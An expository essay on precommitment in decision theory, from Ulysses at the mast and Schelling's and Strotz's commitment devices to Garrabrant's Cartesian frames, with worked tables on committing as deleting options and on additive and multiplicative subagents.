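# Precommitment and Subagents: How Decision Theory Models an Agent That Binds Its Future Self

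## What precommitment is and what "subagent" can mean

Precommitment is an act by which an agent removes some of its own later options, or makes them less attractive, before the time comes to choose among them. Economists, philosophers and game theorists all study it, partly because it is puzzling. A person can leave an unwanted option unused, so removing it should not help. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), grants that most people would normally rather have more money and more jobs to choose from, but treats precommitment as an exception. It arises in what philosophers call dynamic choice, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a series of choices can serve a person badly even though each one seems well suited to that person's concerns.

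The stock example of precommitment is Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) in Book XII of Homer's *Odyssey*. The enchantress Circe warns him that the Sirens sing passing sailors to their deaths, and she recommends plugging the crew's ears with wax. If Ulysses wants to listen, the men must bind him upright on a crosspiece halfway up the mast, and they must bind him tighter if he begs for release. He gives the crew these orders and plugs their ears. When the Sirens sing, he longs to hear more and frowns at the crew to set him free, but two of them, Eurylochus and Perimedes, add stronger ropes. The men untie him once the ship is out of earshot.

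Ulysses gives up the freedom to leave the mast while the song lasts. The person who acts later is the same man, with the same memories, but he wants the opposite of what he wanted when he ordered his crew to bind him. Because he is bound, he can hear the song and still sail home, whereas an unbound listener would die on the island and the rowers, with wax in their ears, hear nothing. The Sirens promise knowledge, including everything the Greeks and Trojans suffered at Troy, and the Dickinson College Commentaries on the poem read the episode as a meeting of two drives in Ulysses, one towards home and one towards finding things out.

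An option is something the agent can do at the moment of choice, such as staying at the mast or heading for the island. The environment is everything else that affects the result, which for Ulysses includes the wind, the crew's obedience and whether the Sirens sing. An outcome is what the option and the environment produce together. The ropes change only the options, since the Sirens still sing and the later Ulysses still wants to join them. A drug that dulled his taste for music might also have kept him on course, but it would have done so by changing what he wanted.

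The options also have to be the agent's own. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but close to the truth about constitutions, and adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Ulysses did this to other people, but it supported his own precommitment, since a crew that could hear the song would have had little reason to keep rowing.

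### Predictions, intentions, promises and ordinary choices

Ulysses asks to be tied up because he predicts that he will beg to be released, but the prediction alone would not hold him. An intention is different from a prediction, though the same words can express either. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example "I am going to fail this exam." A student who has not opened a book says this as a prediction, while a student who plans to hand in a blank sheet says it to express an intention. Either student can still try to pass.

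Intending is easily confused with precommitting. *Precommitments*, an online essay about cooperation, at first defined a precommitment as any commitment about one's own future behaviour, including New Year's resolutions. A reader objected that the word normally also implies a restriction on future choices, and that the essay switched between the two meanings. The author then amended the definition to say that such commitments typically narrow one's options. The objection is reasonable, because someone who privately resolves to go to the gym has the same options in February, with the same consequences, as they would have had without the resolution. Telling friends changes this a little, because giving up would then be embarrassing. Some philosophers think that a plan can bind a person merely because they adopted it, even if nothing restricts their later choices. They call this resolute choice,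 and it is an alternative to precommitment rather than a form of it.

A promise comes closer to precommitment, since breaking one usually carries a penalty. But the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) points out in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that a promise needs an addressee, who can always release the person who made it. Someone who promises himself never to smoke again is both parties, so unlike Ulysses tied to the mast, he can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette. This is why a promise to oneself has no standing in contract law.

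Even a promise to someone else may leave every option open. Later on the same voyage, Ulysses makes his men swear not to touch the sun-god's cattle. Contrary winds then keep the ship on the island for a month, and the food runs out. The oath has left the cattle within easy reach, and Eurylochus, who had tightened the ropes, persuades the others to slaughter the best of them. He says that even if the gods drown them for it, he would rather die at once than starve slowly.

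Ordinary choices are the hardest to distinguish from precommitment, because every choice rules out some others. A traveller who buys a plane ticket, for example, has less money for everything else. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) wanted to open their review, *Commitment Contracts*, with a one-line definition of a "commitment device", the economists' term for an arrangement by which people hold themselves to their own plans. They found that they could not define it without asking why people enter the arrangement. Buying a concert ticket in advance is normally an ordinary purchase, but a season pass to the opera may be a commitment device if the buyer wants to become more cultured and doubts that the wish will last.

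Schelling contrasts two hotel guests who both know that they will want to watch the late film. One provides for that wish by making sure his room has a television, while the other tries to defeat it by asking for a room without one. Schelling adds that he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. An observer who saw only the bookings might not be able to tell whether the second guest was precommitting or was just indifferent to television. This is a problem for economists, who mostly prefer to work from choices without considering motives.

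### How people bind themselves, and why

The ropes remove an option outright. So does a more drastic remedy that Schelling (1978) mentions in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*: some people who want to lose weight have a surgeon wire their jaws shut.

The other way is to leave the option in place and attach a penalty to it. Bryan and his co-authors imagine a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract before a ten-mile training session to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. She can still walk, and whether she does depends on how much she would pay, late in the run, to stop running.

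Bryan and colleagues put both methods on one scale, treating removal as an infinitely large penalty at the far end. At the soft end they place devices whose only penalty is psychological, such as a savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". A single scale is convenient for modelling, but the two methods fail in different ways. If Rachel misjudges how tired she will be, she walks and also loses the $1,000, which leaves her worse off than if she had signed nothing. A person with wired jaws cannot fail in that way, but also cannot change course if the plan turns out to be a bad one. Elster also lists making an option available only after a delay and keeping oneself from learning that it exists. Delay is a penalty in time, while ignorance works much like removal, since nobody can choose an option they do not know about. For example, Ulysses would not have needed ropes if he had worn the wax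 himself, because he would not have heard the Sirens.

People also bind themselves for two different purposes, which two papers from the mid-1950s describe. The first is to change what somebody else does. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling traced this idea to his time as a graduate student, when he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) develops it with the example of a house sale. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so won't believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would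 walk away. The seller can see this and does best to accept $16,000.

The seller must fully understand the bet; otherwise, Schelling says, the buyer has given up flexibility needlessly. The bet is also not quite as firm as it looks, because the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to have the buyer released, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing.

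The second purpose is to control one's own later conduct, with no opponent involved. The economist Robert Strotz used the Ulysses story as the epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined a consumer who plans his spending over time, and asked whether the consumer would keep to the plan even if everything turned out as expected. Strotz concluded that he generally would not, because people weigh a pleasure partly by how far off it is, and that distance shrinks as time passes. A consumer who foresees this may "precommit" his later behaviour, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his future self. As an example, Strotz said that he took his own annual salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest on the earlier money.

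Strotz's arrangement, unlike the house buyer's bet, would work just as well if nobody else knew of it. Strotz also expects that he will later want to spend faster than he now thinks wise, whereas the house buyer wants the house at a low price both before and after his bet. Nothing in the example requires the buyer to distrust himself, and Bryan and colleagues exclude bargaining cases like his from their definition. Still, both men restrict their own later options, so it is reasonable to call both cases precommitment.

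Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people do not precommit more often. His answer was that people are uncertain about what they will want and what opportunities will come up, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

### Three meanings of "subagent"

Descriptions of precommitment often involve more agents than people. The term "subagent" can refer to at least three relations, and there is an example of each on Ulysses' ship.

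Sometimes a subagent is a component of a larger agent. Ulysses, for example, is one member of the ship's company that sails past the island. In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant uses the example of a football player on a team. What the team does depends on the choices of both the player and the teammates.

"Subagent" can also mean a later stage of one person, treated as a separate chooser, such as Ulysses within earshot of the Sirens as distinct from the Ulysses who gave the orders. Strotz goes furthest, writing that the individual over time "is an infinity of individuals". Schelling says only that people behave as if two selves took turns in command. He also denies that every change of mood brings a new self in his sense. A man who is a warrior by day and a romantic by night doesn't qualify, because the warrior has no wish to spoil the romantic's evening.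 Schelling has in mind rival selves, such as a smoker and a self who wants healthy lungs and cares very much what happens while the smoker is in charge.

In the remaining sense, a subagent is the same agent with fewer options. Garrabrant writes that when he precommits not to do something, he is in effect replacing himself with a weaker agent. He is drawing on his theory of Cartesian frames, which describes an agent by a table of its options against the possible states of its environment. In this sense, the tied Ulysses is a subagent of an untied Ulysses who hears the same song, whether or not either of them has changed his mind.

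These relations don't always occur together. If the crew had refused to tie him, the Ulysses who heard the Sirens would still have been a later self, but with all his options open. After his bet, one of the house buyer's options costs $5,000 more, yet he may want just what he wanted the day before. A rower belongs to the ship's company but is neither a stage of Ulysses nor a restricted version of him.

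Garrabrant nevertheless holds that the team member and the precommitted agent are best thought of as one concept, and cites as partial support that a single short definition covers both. That definition does not refer to what anyone wants. Strotz and Schelling, by contrast, speak of several selves because they see a conflict of wants. Where there is no such conflict, as with the warrior and the romantic, Schelling does not invoke rival selves. So there are two different grounds for counting the bound person as a further agent, and an argument that supports one may not support the other.

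A theorist can also model Ulysses without the extra agent, as one man who preferred a voyage on which he could not leave the mast to one on which he could. Schelling wavered on this. When pressed, he insisted only that it is useful, for some purposes, to view people as if they were rival selves, but then admitted to wondering whether there was any reason to rule out that they literally are. Counting the bound self as another agent might yield predictions that the one-man description misses, or help settle whose wishes the crew should respect when Ulysses signals to be untied. If it does neither, it may be only a vivid way of saying that he has restricted his later choices.

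## Committing as the removal of options from an agent

A theorist who calls the tied Ulysses a subagent of the untied one needs an exact account of what an agent is and which options the ropes remove. Garrabrant developed such an account in a series of online posts in 2020, and *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of it to philosophers. Decision theorists usually start with a set of possible acts and ask which is best. The 2021 paper is about the set itself, including how it shrinks when an agent commits.

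### Frames as tables

A Cartesian frame C = (A, E, ·) consists of a set A of the agent's options, a set E of states the environment might be in, and a function · that takes an option a and a state e and returns an outcome, a · e. The outcomes belong to a set W, whose members Garrabrant calls possible worlds. If A and E are small, the frame fits in a table with a row for each option, a column for each state and an outcome in each cell.

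The paper's example is a driver choosing a route. The seaside road has a good view in sunshine, but cloud hides the view, and rain also makes her late. The highway gets her there on time in any weather. She then finds a country road that is as fast as the highway, has a nice view and is equally good in any weather. Each outcome has a number for how much she likes it.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
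| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The "worlds" here are numbers, but they can be as detailed as the modeller likes. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) uses the example of an agent who either carries an umbrella or doesn't, on a day that turns out rainy or sunny, which gives four worlds, such as "umbrella, rain". Garrabrant describes the rows as ways the agent can choose to be, rather than as actions, so a row can be a whole plan for how to behave.

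Some tables contain more rows or columns than they need. Two rows are duplicates if they have the same outcome in every column, and two columns are duplicates if they have the same outcome in every row. Describing the outcomes less finely can create duplicates. For example, a friend who is waiting for the driver and cares only whether she is late would list just two outcomes, "late" and "not late", so rows or columns that differ in the driver's table may be duplicates in the friend's.

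| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | late | on time | on time |
| Highway | on time | on time | on time |
| Country road | on time | on time | on time |

The highway and the country road are now duplicates, and so are cloud and sun. Deleting one of each pair leaves a table with two rows and two columns, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the biextensional collapse of the frame. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if their collapses are the same except for their labels. Garrabrant and colleagues treat equivalent frames as the same situation, reasoning that two acts with exactly the same results are one act for the agent.

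### Deleting rows

Committing removes rows from such a table. Given a frame C = (A, E, ·) and a subset B of the agent's options, Commit^B(C) is the frame (B, E, ⋆), where b ⋆ e = b · e for every b in B and e in E. This keeps the rows in B, deletes the other rows, and leaves the columns and remaining cells unchanged. Commit^∖B(C) deletes the rows in B and keeps the others.

If the driver commits to not taking the country road, she keeps the top two rows of her table. The best outcome, 7, and the worst, 1, are both still possible. But before committing she could guarantee a 6 whatever the weather, and now she can guarantee only a 5, by taking the highway. To have any chance of more than 5, she has to risk getting 1.

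In Garrabrant's terms, an agent can ensure a property of the outcome if some row has that property in every column, and can prevent it if some row has it in no column. The agent controls the property if she can do both. Deleting rows never increases what an agent can ensure, prevent or control. Someone who commits to carrying an umbrella can still ensure that she has one, but she no longer controls whether she has one, because no row is left in which she goes without.

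The ropes that tie Ulysses to the mast don't add to what he can ensure, even though he seems to gain control by being tied up. Suppose that his rows are staying at the mast and making for the island, and that the columns are the crew rowing on and the crew steering for the island. He gets home only if he stays and they row on. The ropes delete the row in which he leaves, but he could already choose the row in which he stays. The wax in the rowers' ears does add to what he can ensure, because it deletes the column in which they steer for the island, so he can now ensure that he gets home by staying. Garrabrant calls the deletion of columns "assuming" and treats it as the mirror image of committing. Ulysses needs the ropes as well only because he would not choose to stay, which a frame does not represent.

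The committing definition of an additive subagent extends the operation to any pair of frames. C is an additive subagent of D, written C ◁₊ D, if there are sets X, Y and Z, with X contained in Y, and a function f from Y × Z to W that meet two conditions:

- C is equivalent to the frame with options X, states Z and outcomes f(x, z).
- D is equivalent to the frame with options Y, states Z and outcomes f(y, z).

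Informally, C's table is D's table with some rows missing, ignoring duplicates. C is called an "additive" subagent because adding the missing options to it restores D. The other main kind of subagent, multiplicative, is a member of a team. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (Garrabrant, 2020) describes additive subagents as having fewer options and multiplicative subagents as having less refined options.

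X may be the whole of Y, so every agent is an additive subagent of itself. The relation is also transitive. If the driver gives up one road on Monday and another on Tuesday, Tuesday's driver is an additive subagent of the driver who had all three roads.

However, the definition doesn't specify how the rows came to be missing. In the paper, the driver starts with two roads and then discovers the third. Garrabrant and his co-authors later take the same two tables in the opposite order, as a driver with three roads who commits to not using one of them. A landslide across the country road would also leave her with the two-row table, so an agent can be an additive subagent of another without anybody having committed to anything. The definition fits the position that a precommitted agent ends up in, but it doesn't require that the agent removed its own options.

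### Brothers and repeated commitments

A person who makes a commitment has what Garrabrant calls a brother, the counterfactual version of them who made the opposite commitment. In his example, a person who precommitted to carry an umbrella has a brother who precommitted not to. Unlike two members of a team, brothers never act together, because at most one of them exists.

A second definition of additive subagents uses the idea of brothers to build the larger agent out of the smaller ones. The operation is called the sum, and *cartesian frames definitions*, an online list of the theory's definitions, defines it in full. The agent of a sum can choose any row from either frame, and each column of the sum is a pair of columns, one from each frame. The umbrella carrier and his brother have one row each and face two kinds of weather, so their sum has two rows and four columns.

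| | Rain either way | Rain only if he carries it | Rain only if he doesn't | Sun either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | umbrella, sun |
| Doesn't | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

In the two middle columns, the weather depends on which brother turns up. Deleting them gives back the original table, in which one man chooses whether to carry an umbrella and the weather doesn't depend on his choice. Garrabrant calls a sum with some of its columns removed a sub-sum, provided that each of the two frames being summed can still be recovered from it, up to equivalence. C is then an additive subagent of D if it has a brother in D, meaning another frame such that some sub-sum of the two is equivalent to D.

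Dropping the middle columns is reasonable when the environment is the weather, but if it includes other people who know about the commitment, those columns may describe exactly what the agent hopes for.

An agent can have more than one brother. If the driver has given up the country road, one brother is a driver who may take only the country road, and another is a driver who may take either the country road or the highway. Combining her with the second brother produces two highway rows, but because they are identical, the result is still equivalent to the table with three roads.

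Committing to the same thing a second time has no further effect, because the first commitment already deleted every row outside B. Mathematicians call such an operation idempotent. This slightly oversimplifies real bonds. Ulysses' men added more ropes, presumably because they thought the first ones might not hold. In a frame, the first ropes either removed the option or didn't, and if they did, the others are redundant.

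Commitments to different things do accumulate. If the driver gives up the country road and then the seaside, only the highway is left, and every cell contains a 5. The operation has kept all three columns, but they are now duplicates, so the table collapses to one cell. The weather still varies, but it no longer affects any outcome the table distinguishes.

### Committing to an outcome

People often commit to a result, such as being on time, without listing the acts they are giving up. The theory represents this with a set S of acceptable outcomes. Commit^S(C) keeps only the rows whose outcomes all lie in S, and Commit^∖S(C) keeps the rest.

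Let S be the outcomes worth at least 5 to the driver, which are also the ones in which she is on time. Commit^S then leaves her with the highway and the country road, and Commit^∖S leaves her with the seaside road. The seaside road makes her late only when it rains, so Commit^∖S is not a commitment to being late. A commitment to being late would keep only the rows that guarantee lateness. There are none, so it would leave a frame with no rows, and so an agent with no options.

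The same thing happens if she commits to getting a 7, since no road guarantees that. People often make commitments like this, as when an athlete vows to win. A frame can represent the athlete's commitment to a training plan, because the athlete can choose a plan, but a commitment to winning leaves the agent with no options.

Outcome commitments have one technical advantage over commitments to particular rows. An outcome commitment never keeps one of two duplicate rows and deletes the other, because either both rows guarantee S or neither does. A commitment to particular rows can delete only one of the duplicates, which leaves the collapsed table unchanged.

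### Options that would have gone unused

By the committing definition, an agent can become smaller by giving up an option it would never have taken. The driver would never take the highway while the country road is open, because the country road is better in every weather. If she commits to not using the highway, the table loses a row and is no longer equivalent to the old one. She has therefore become a smaller agent, even though she will drive exactly as she would have anyway.

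The friend's table allows a different kind of empty commitment. The highway and the country road are duplicates there, so giving up either one leaves an equivalent frame. Under the definition, then, giving up an option is a real restriction when that option has results that no other option has, even if nobody would have wanted them. Whether an option has such results depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes, so giving up the country road is a real restriction in the driver's own table but not in her friend's.

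Because the definition ignores motives, an observer can draw the frame without knowing why Schelling's hotel guest asked for a room without a television. The guest has lost the same option whatever his reason. But the definition covers far too many cases to explain why people bind themselves. A lifelong teetotaller who promises not to drink tonight becomes an additive subagent, just as an alcoholic who makes that promise does. So does a traveller who has bought a plane ticket and can no longer spend the money on something else.

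### Conditional commitments

An agent might commit to carrying an umbrella if it rains, but leave her choice open for sunny days. The simple umbrella table has no row for this. If she can see the weather before deciding, Garrabrant uses a larger table, in which each row is a policy that specifies what she does in rain and in sun.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella | umbrella |
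| Never carry | none | none |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella | none |
| Carry only in sun | none | umbrella |

The conditional commitment keeps the rows "always carry" and "carry only in rain". They agree in the rain column and differ in the sun column, as they should, because the commitment settles only what she does in the rain. The conditional commitment is also an outcome commitment, with S containing every world except "no umbrella, rain".

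If the agent can't see the weather, she has only the rows "always carry" and "never carry". The same S then leaves her with only "always carry", so her promise about rainy days also removes her choice on sunny days. How much freedom a conditional commitment removes therefore depends partly on what the agent can find out before acting.

Commitments can also affect what an agent can observe, in Garrabrant's sense. An agent can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of her rows, she has a row that matches the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't. With all four policies, she can do this. If she commits to ignoring the weather, she keeps only "always carry" and "never carry". She can then no longer observe the rain in this sense, even though she can still see it, and her table is identical to that of someone who cannot know the weather.

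If she goes further and commits to "always carry", she counts as observing everything. She has only one row left, so any rule of the form "do this if it rains, and that if it doesn't" amounts to doing the same thing in both cases, and she can follow it trivially. Garrabrant acknowledges that this is counter-intuitive. He explains that the theory is about what choices an agent can make, and the nearest thing to an input in such a theory is whatever the agent can make those choices depend on.

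The condition may also concern what another person does. Garrabrant uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. In his version, the proposer can offer either 6 or 3 of 12 units. The responder has four policies, because she can accept or reject each offer. If she commits to rejecting 3, she keeps two of them: accepting only 6, and rejecting both. The proposer's two columns are unchanged. If he knows about the commitment, he would do better to offer 6. This could be her whole reason for committing, but the operation itself does not make one column more likely than the other.

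### Penalties

Penalties, such as the $1,000 that the runner Rachel owes her friend if she walks, are a problem for the definition of committing as removing options, because a penalty changes the outcomes of an option without removing it.

Suppose the driver agrees to pay a forfeit worth 2 to her if she takes the country road, so that the road is now worth 4 in every weather. The highway gives her 5, so she will never take the country road and will behave just like a driver who has given it up altogether. But the driver with the forfeit is not an additive subagent of the original driver, because every outcome in an additive subagent's table must also appear in the larger agent's table, and the original table contains no 4.

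A forfeit of 1 makes the country road worth 5 in every weather, the same as the highway, so the table reduces to the one she would have had if she had given up the country road completely. A forfeit of 1 therefore counts as a commitment, even though the larger forfeit of 2 does not. This happens only because the outcomes are just numbers. If they also included which road she took and whether she paid, even the smaller forfeit would create a new outcome, and neither forfeit would fit the definition.

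Garrabrant and his co-authors do not discuss penalties, but we can include them by drawing the larger table as it stands before the agent has signed anything. If we leave out the environment, Rachel's table has just one column.

| Option | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Don't sign, run | runs |
| Don't sign, walk | walks |
| Sign, run | runs |
| Sign, walk | walks and pays $1,000 |

If the outcomes include only what she does and what she pays, the two rows in which she runs are duplicates. That leaves three distinct options: running, walking without paying, and walking and paying $1,000. Signing the contract removes the option of walking without paying. The Rachel who has signed is therefore an additive subagent of the Rachel who is deciding whether to sign.

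This seems a fair description of what a penalty does, and it covers both penalties and outright removal. But it doesn't depend on the amount of the penalty. A contract for $1 would delete the same row as a contract for $1,000, and neither table shows whether Rachel will run. A frame also can't represent removal as the extreme end of a scale of penalties, which is how Bryan and his co-authors treat it, because raising the penalty changes the contents of a cell and never deletes the row.

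Unreliable bonds also change some of the entries in a row without removing the row. If the crew might give in and untie Ulysses, trying to reach the island is still one of his options, and it succeeds in some columns and fails in others.

### What a frame leaves out

Several of these difficulties arise because a frame contains so little. Garrabrant says in the introductory post that the theory is about what agents could do, not what they do or should do. The operations never use the numbers in the driver's table as preferences, so Commit^B would work just as well if B contained only her worst road. Ulysses' table would also stay the same when he stops wanting to go home and starts wanting to join the Sirens.

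Frames also contain no probabilities, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as unfinished work. They write that adding a probability measure over the environment would let them express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. They expect adding a theory of utility to be more straightforward.

How much the driver loses by giving up the country road depends on the probabilities of rain, cloud and sun, which can change while the frame stays the same. If all three are equally likely, the seaside road has an expected value of about 4.3, compared with 5 for the highway and 6 for the country road, so giving up the country road lowers her expected value by 1. On a day with an 80% chance of sun, a 20% chance of cloud and no chance of rain, the seaside road has an expected value of 6.6. She would take it anyway, so she loses nothing by giving up the country road.

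The tables also leave out time. Garrabrant describes an additive subagent as the same agent after making a commitment, but "after" is his interpretation, since neither table comes earlier than the other. Frames can still represent processes that unfold over time if each row is a policy and each world is a whole history, as Rohin Shah explained in an issue of the *Alignment Newsletter* about the theory.

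Garrabrant models an agent that persists through time by moving its past choices from the agent into the environment, as if an earlier self had become a teammate. This method doesn't use committing, and a later self is a multiplicative subagent, whereas a committed self is an additive one. He later developed a separate theory, finite factored sets, in which time has a larger role, and discussed it in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021).

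Finally, frames leave out deliberation. The theory assumes that an agent can freely choose any of its rows, and the paper quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that is within the agent's power "to make true if he pleases". By that standard, a private resolution to go to the gym does not remove the row for staying at home. A defender of resolute choice might draw the table without that row. The definition of committing cannot determine which table to use, because it applies only after someone has decided what the agent's options are.

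## A team leader who gives up the power to delegate

Garrabrant's other example of a subagent is a football player, who hasn't given up any of the team's options because he could never choose them by himself. Garrabrant therefore needs a definition loose enough to cover both the player and the driver who gives up a road.

### The player and the team

The team's frame is D = (B, F, ⋆). The rows in B are things the team might do, such as attacking down the left, and the columns in F cover everything outside the team, including the rivals and the referee. A second table, M = (A, T, ⋄), describes the inside of the team. Its rows are the player's options, its columns are the joint choices his teammates might make, and each cell contains one of the team's options. For instance, if he passes left and the winger runs forward, the cell contains "attack down the left".

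Using each cell of M as the team's action in D gives the player's frame, D°(M) = (A, T × F, •), where a • (t, f) = (a ⋄ t) ⋆ f. His choice a and his teammates' choice t determine the team's action, which combines with the outside state f to produce the outcome. In this frame, his teammates are part of the environment, just as the rivals are.

Currying means taking a function's inputs one at a time. By the currying definition, C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if C ≃ D°(M) for some table M of this kind. Garrabrant describes M as a game that C's agent plays to help decide what D's agent does.

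The driver who has given up the country road fits this definition too. Her M has a single column because nobody else affects which road she takes. The row "seaside" contains "seaside", the row "highway" contains "highway", and the country road doesn't appear. In general, C is an additive subagent of D if some suitable M has only one column. It is a multiplicative subagent, written C ◁× D, if some suitable M contains all of D's options.

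Garrabrant and colleagues also define multiplicative subagents without M, by moving choices from the agent into the environment. C ◁× D if there are sets X, Y and Z, and a function w that gives an outcome w(x, y, z), such that:

- C is equivalent to the frame with options X and states Y × Z.
- D is equivalent to the frame with options X × Y and states Z.

For the football player, X contains his own options, Y contains his teammates' options, and Z contains the states of everything outside the team. The player's frame and the team's frame differ only in whether Y is part of the environment or part of the agent.

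Membership can be nested. In a corporation, a personal assistant might be a subagent of the sales department, and therefore of the whole corporation, but not of the finance department.

The covering definition expresses the same general relation column by column, using morphisms. A morphism from C to D is a translation that lets C's agent play in place of D's. It consists of a function g, which turns each of C's options into one of D's, and a function h, which turns each of D's columns into one of C's. The outcome must be the same in both tables, so a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every option a of C and every column f of D.

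C is then a subagent of D if, for every column e of C, there are a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D with h(f) = e. A column of the player's table specifies what his teammates do as well as what happens outside the team. Once the teammates' actions are fixed, each of the player's actions determines one team action, and g translates the first into the second. If the teammates act differently, the same pass may result in a different team action, so a different column may need a different g.

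### Cake or pie

In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are a team that has to choose between cake and pie, and nothing outside the team affects the result.

| Team | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Choose cake | cake |
| Choose pie | pie |

Alice, the leader, can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob. In her frame, Bob is part of the environment.

| Alice | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
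|---|---|---|
| Choose cake | cake | cake |
| Choose pie | pie | pie |
| Leave it to Bob | cake | pie |

Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the team. Her three options and Bob's two make six joint choices. Three lead to cake and three to pie. A table with these six rows and a single column collapses to the team's table, as the definition requires.

The covering definition gives the same answer, but it needs two translations. One turns "leave it to Bob" into the team's choosing cake, for the case where Bob would choose cake, and the other turns it into the team's choosing pie, for the case where he would choose pie. One translation can't cover both cases, because the team's table has one column and h can send it to only one of Alice's. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the covering definition as if one translation had to reach every column, but that condition is too strong, since it would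 exclude Alice.

Now suppose that Alice commits to not delegating. This deletes the third row of her table.

| Alice after committing | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cake | cake | cake |
| Choose pie | pie | pie |

Bob's preference no longer affects anything, so the two columns are duplicates. Deleting one of them leaves the team's own table. The committed Alice is therefore equivalent to the team, and she is also an additive subagent of the Alice who could still delegate. In symbols:

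team ≃ committed Alice ◁₊ Alice ◁× team

So Alice and the team are subagents of each other, which Garrabrant writes as C ⋈ D. They are still not equivalent, because Alice's table has three distinct rows and two distinct columns, while the team's has two rows and one column.

Bob could influence the dessert only if Alice let him, so when she gives up the power to delegate, she alone decides everything that the team decides. Whichever dessert Bob would choose, cake or pie, Alice can choose the other, so he cannot ensure either. The team is therefore not a subagent of Bob, although he is a subagent of the team.

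Alice can ensure exactly what the team can. Garrabrant proves in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020) that if there is a morphism from C to D, then D can ensure everything that C can. Here there are morphisms in both directions. Alice and the team can each ensure cake, and each can ensure pie. The power to delegate doesn't let the team ensure anything more, because leaving the choice to Bob guarantees only that they will have one or the other.

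The result depends on Bob having nothing to contribute that Alice lacks. Suppose one of the desserts is stale, only Bob can tell which, and the table records just whether they get a fresh dessert. Together they can ensure a fresh one if Alice leaves the choice to Bob and Bob picks well. Alice can't ensure it alone, because she doesn't control how Bob picks. By Garrabrant's result, there is no morphism from the team to Alice, so the team is no longer her subagent. If she committed not to delegate, she would now be able to ensure less than the team can.

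Even in the original example, Alice's table might leave out some of her reasons to keep the third option, such as wanting Bob to have what he likes. Nobody outside the team responds to her choice, whereas a rival might if she sent a representative to bargain for her.

### Bob as a coin

Garrabrant compares Bob to a random bit that the environment can't access. A player uses a mixed strategy if she chooses among her options at random, with a fixed probability for each. Alice's third row resembles a mixed strategy because it takes one cell from the cake row and the other from the pie row. If Alice had a coin instead of Bob, the row would be "toss for it". The comparison is loose, since the table doesn't include the probability that Bob chooses cake.

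Alice and the team may be so close because someone who can choose either dessert can also toss a coin between them, and the toss doesn't let her ensure anything new. Garrabrant informally conjectures that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when one can turn each into the other by adding and deleting something like mixed strategies, such as this coin toss. He doesn't have a simple description of all the cases.

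The conjecture fails for infinite frames. Garrabrant's counterexample is a table, which we can read as a guessing game. The agent picks a whole number, 1 or greater, and a letter, x or y. The environment picks a whole number, 0 or greater. If the numbers match, the outcome is the agent's letter. Otherwise, it is z.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and x | z | x | z | z | … |
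| 1 and y | z | y | z | z | … |
| 2 and x | z | z | x | z | … |
| 2 and y | z | z | y | z | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

If the agent commits to never naming "1 and x", column 1 contains a y but no x. The original table has no column like that, so the two tables are not equivalent. If the agent then gives up "1 and y" as well, column 1 contains only z, so it duplicates column 0 and disappears in the collapse. The resulting table is the original with every number raised by one.

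The agent has made two real commitments and is back where it started, so the frames before and after the first commitment are mutual subagents. Mixed strategies don't explain this, because "1 and x" was the only row with an x in column 1 and so can't be a mixture of other rows.

With finitely many options, commitments alone cannot return an agent to its starting point. Each commitment that changes the agent, up to equivalence, lowers the number of distinct rows, and no later commitment can raise it. Alice goes from three rows to two by committing, but the step from the team back to Alice is not a commitment. A member of a team can have more distinct options than the team does, because her table distinguishes acts by how they combine with other people's choices.

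### Splitting a subagent relation into two steps

Some subagents are neither committed versions of the larger agent nor members of it. Suppose the larger group could also have chosen ice cream, but Alice's table still contains only cake and pie. Alice is a subagent of this group in the general sense, but she isn't a multiplicative subagent, since nothing she and Bob do will lead to ice cream. She isn't an additive subagent either, because the result can still depend on Bob.

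The decomposition theorem, which covers such cases, states that C₀ ◁ C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ ◁× C₂ ◁₊ C₁. One can always get from the larger agent to the subagent by first making a commitment and then picking out a member of the resulting team. In the ice-cream case, C₂ is the group after it has ruled out ice cream, and Alice is a member of that group.

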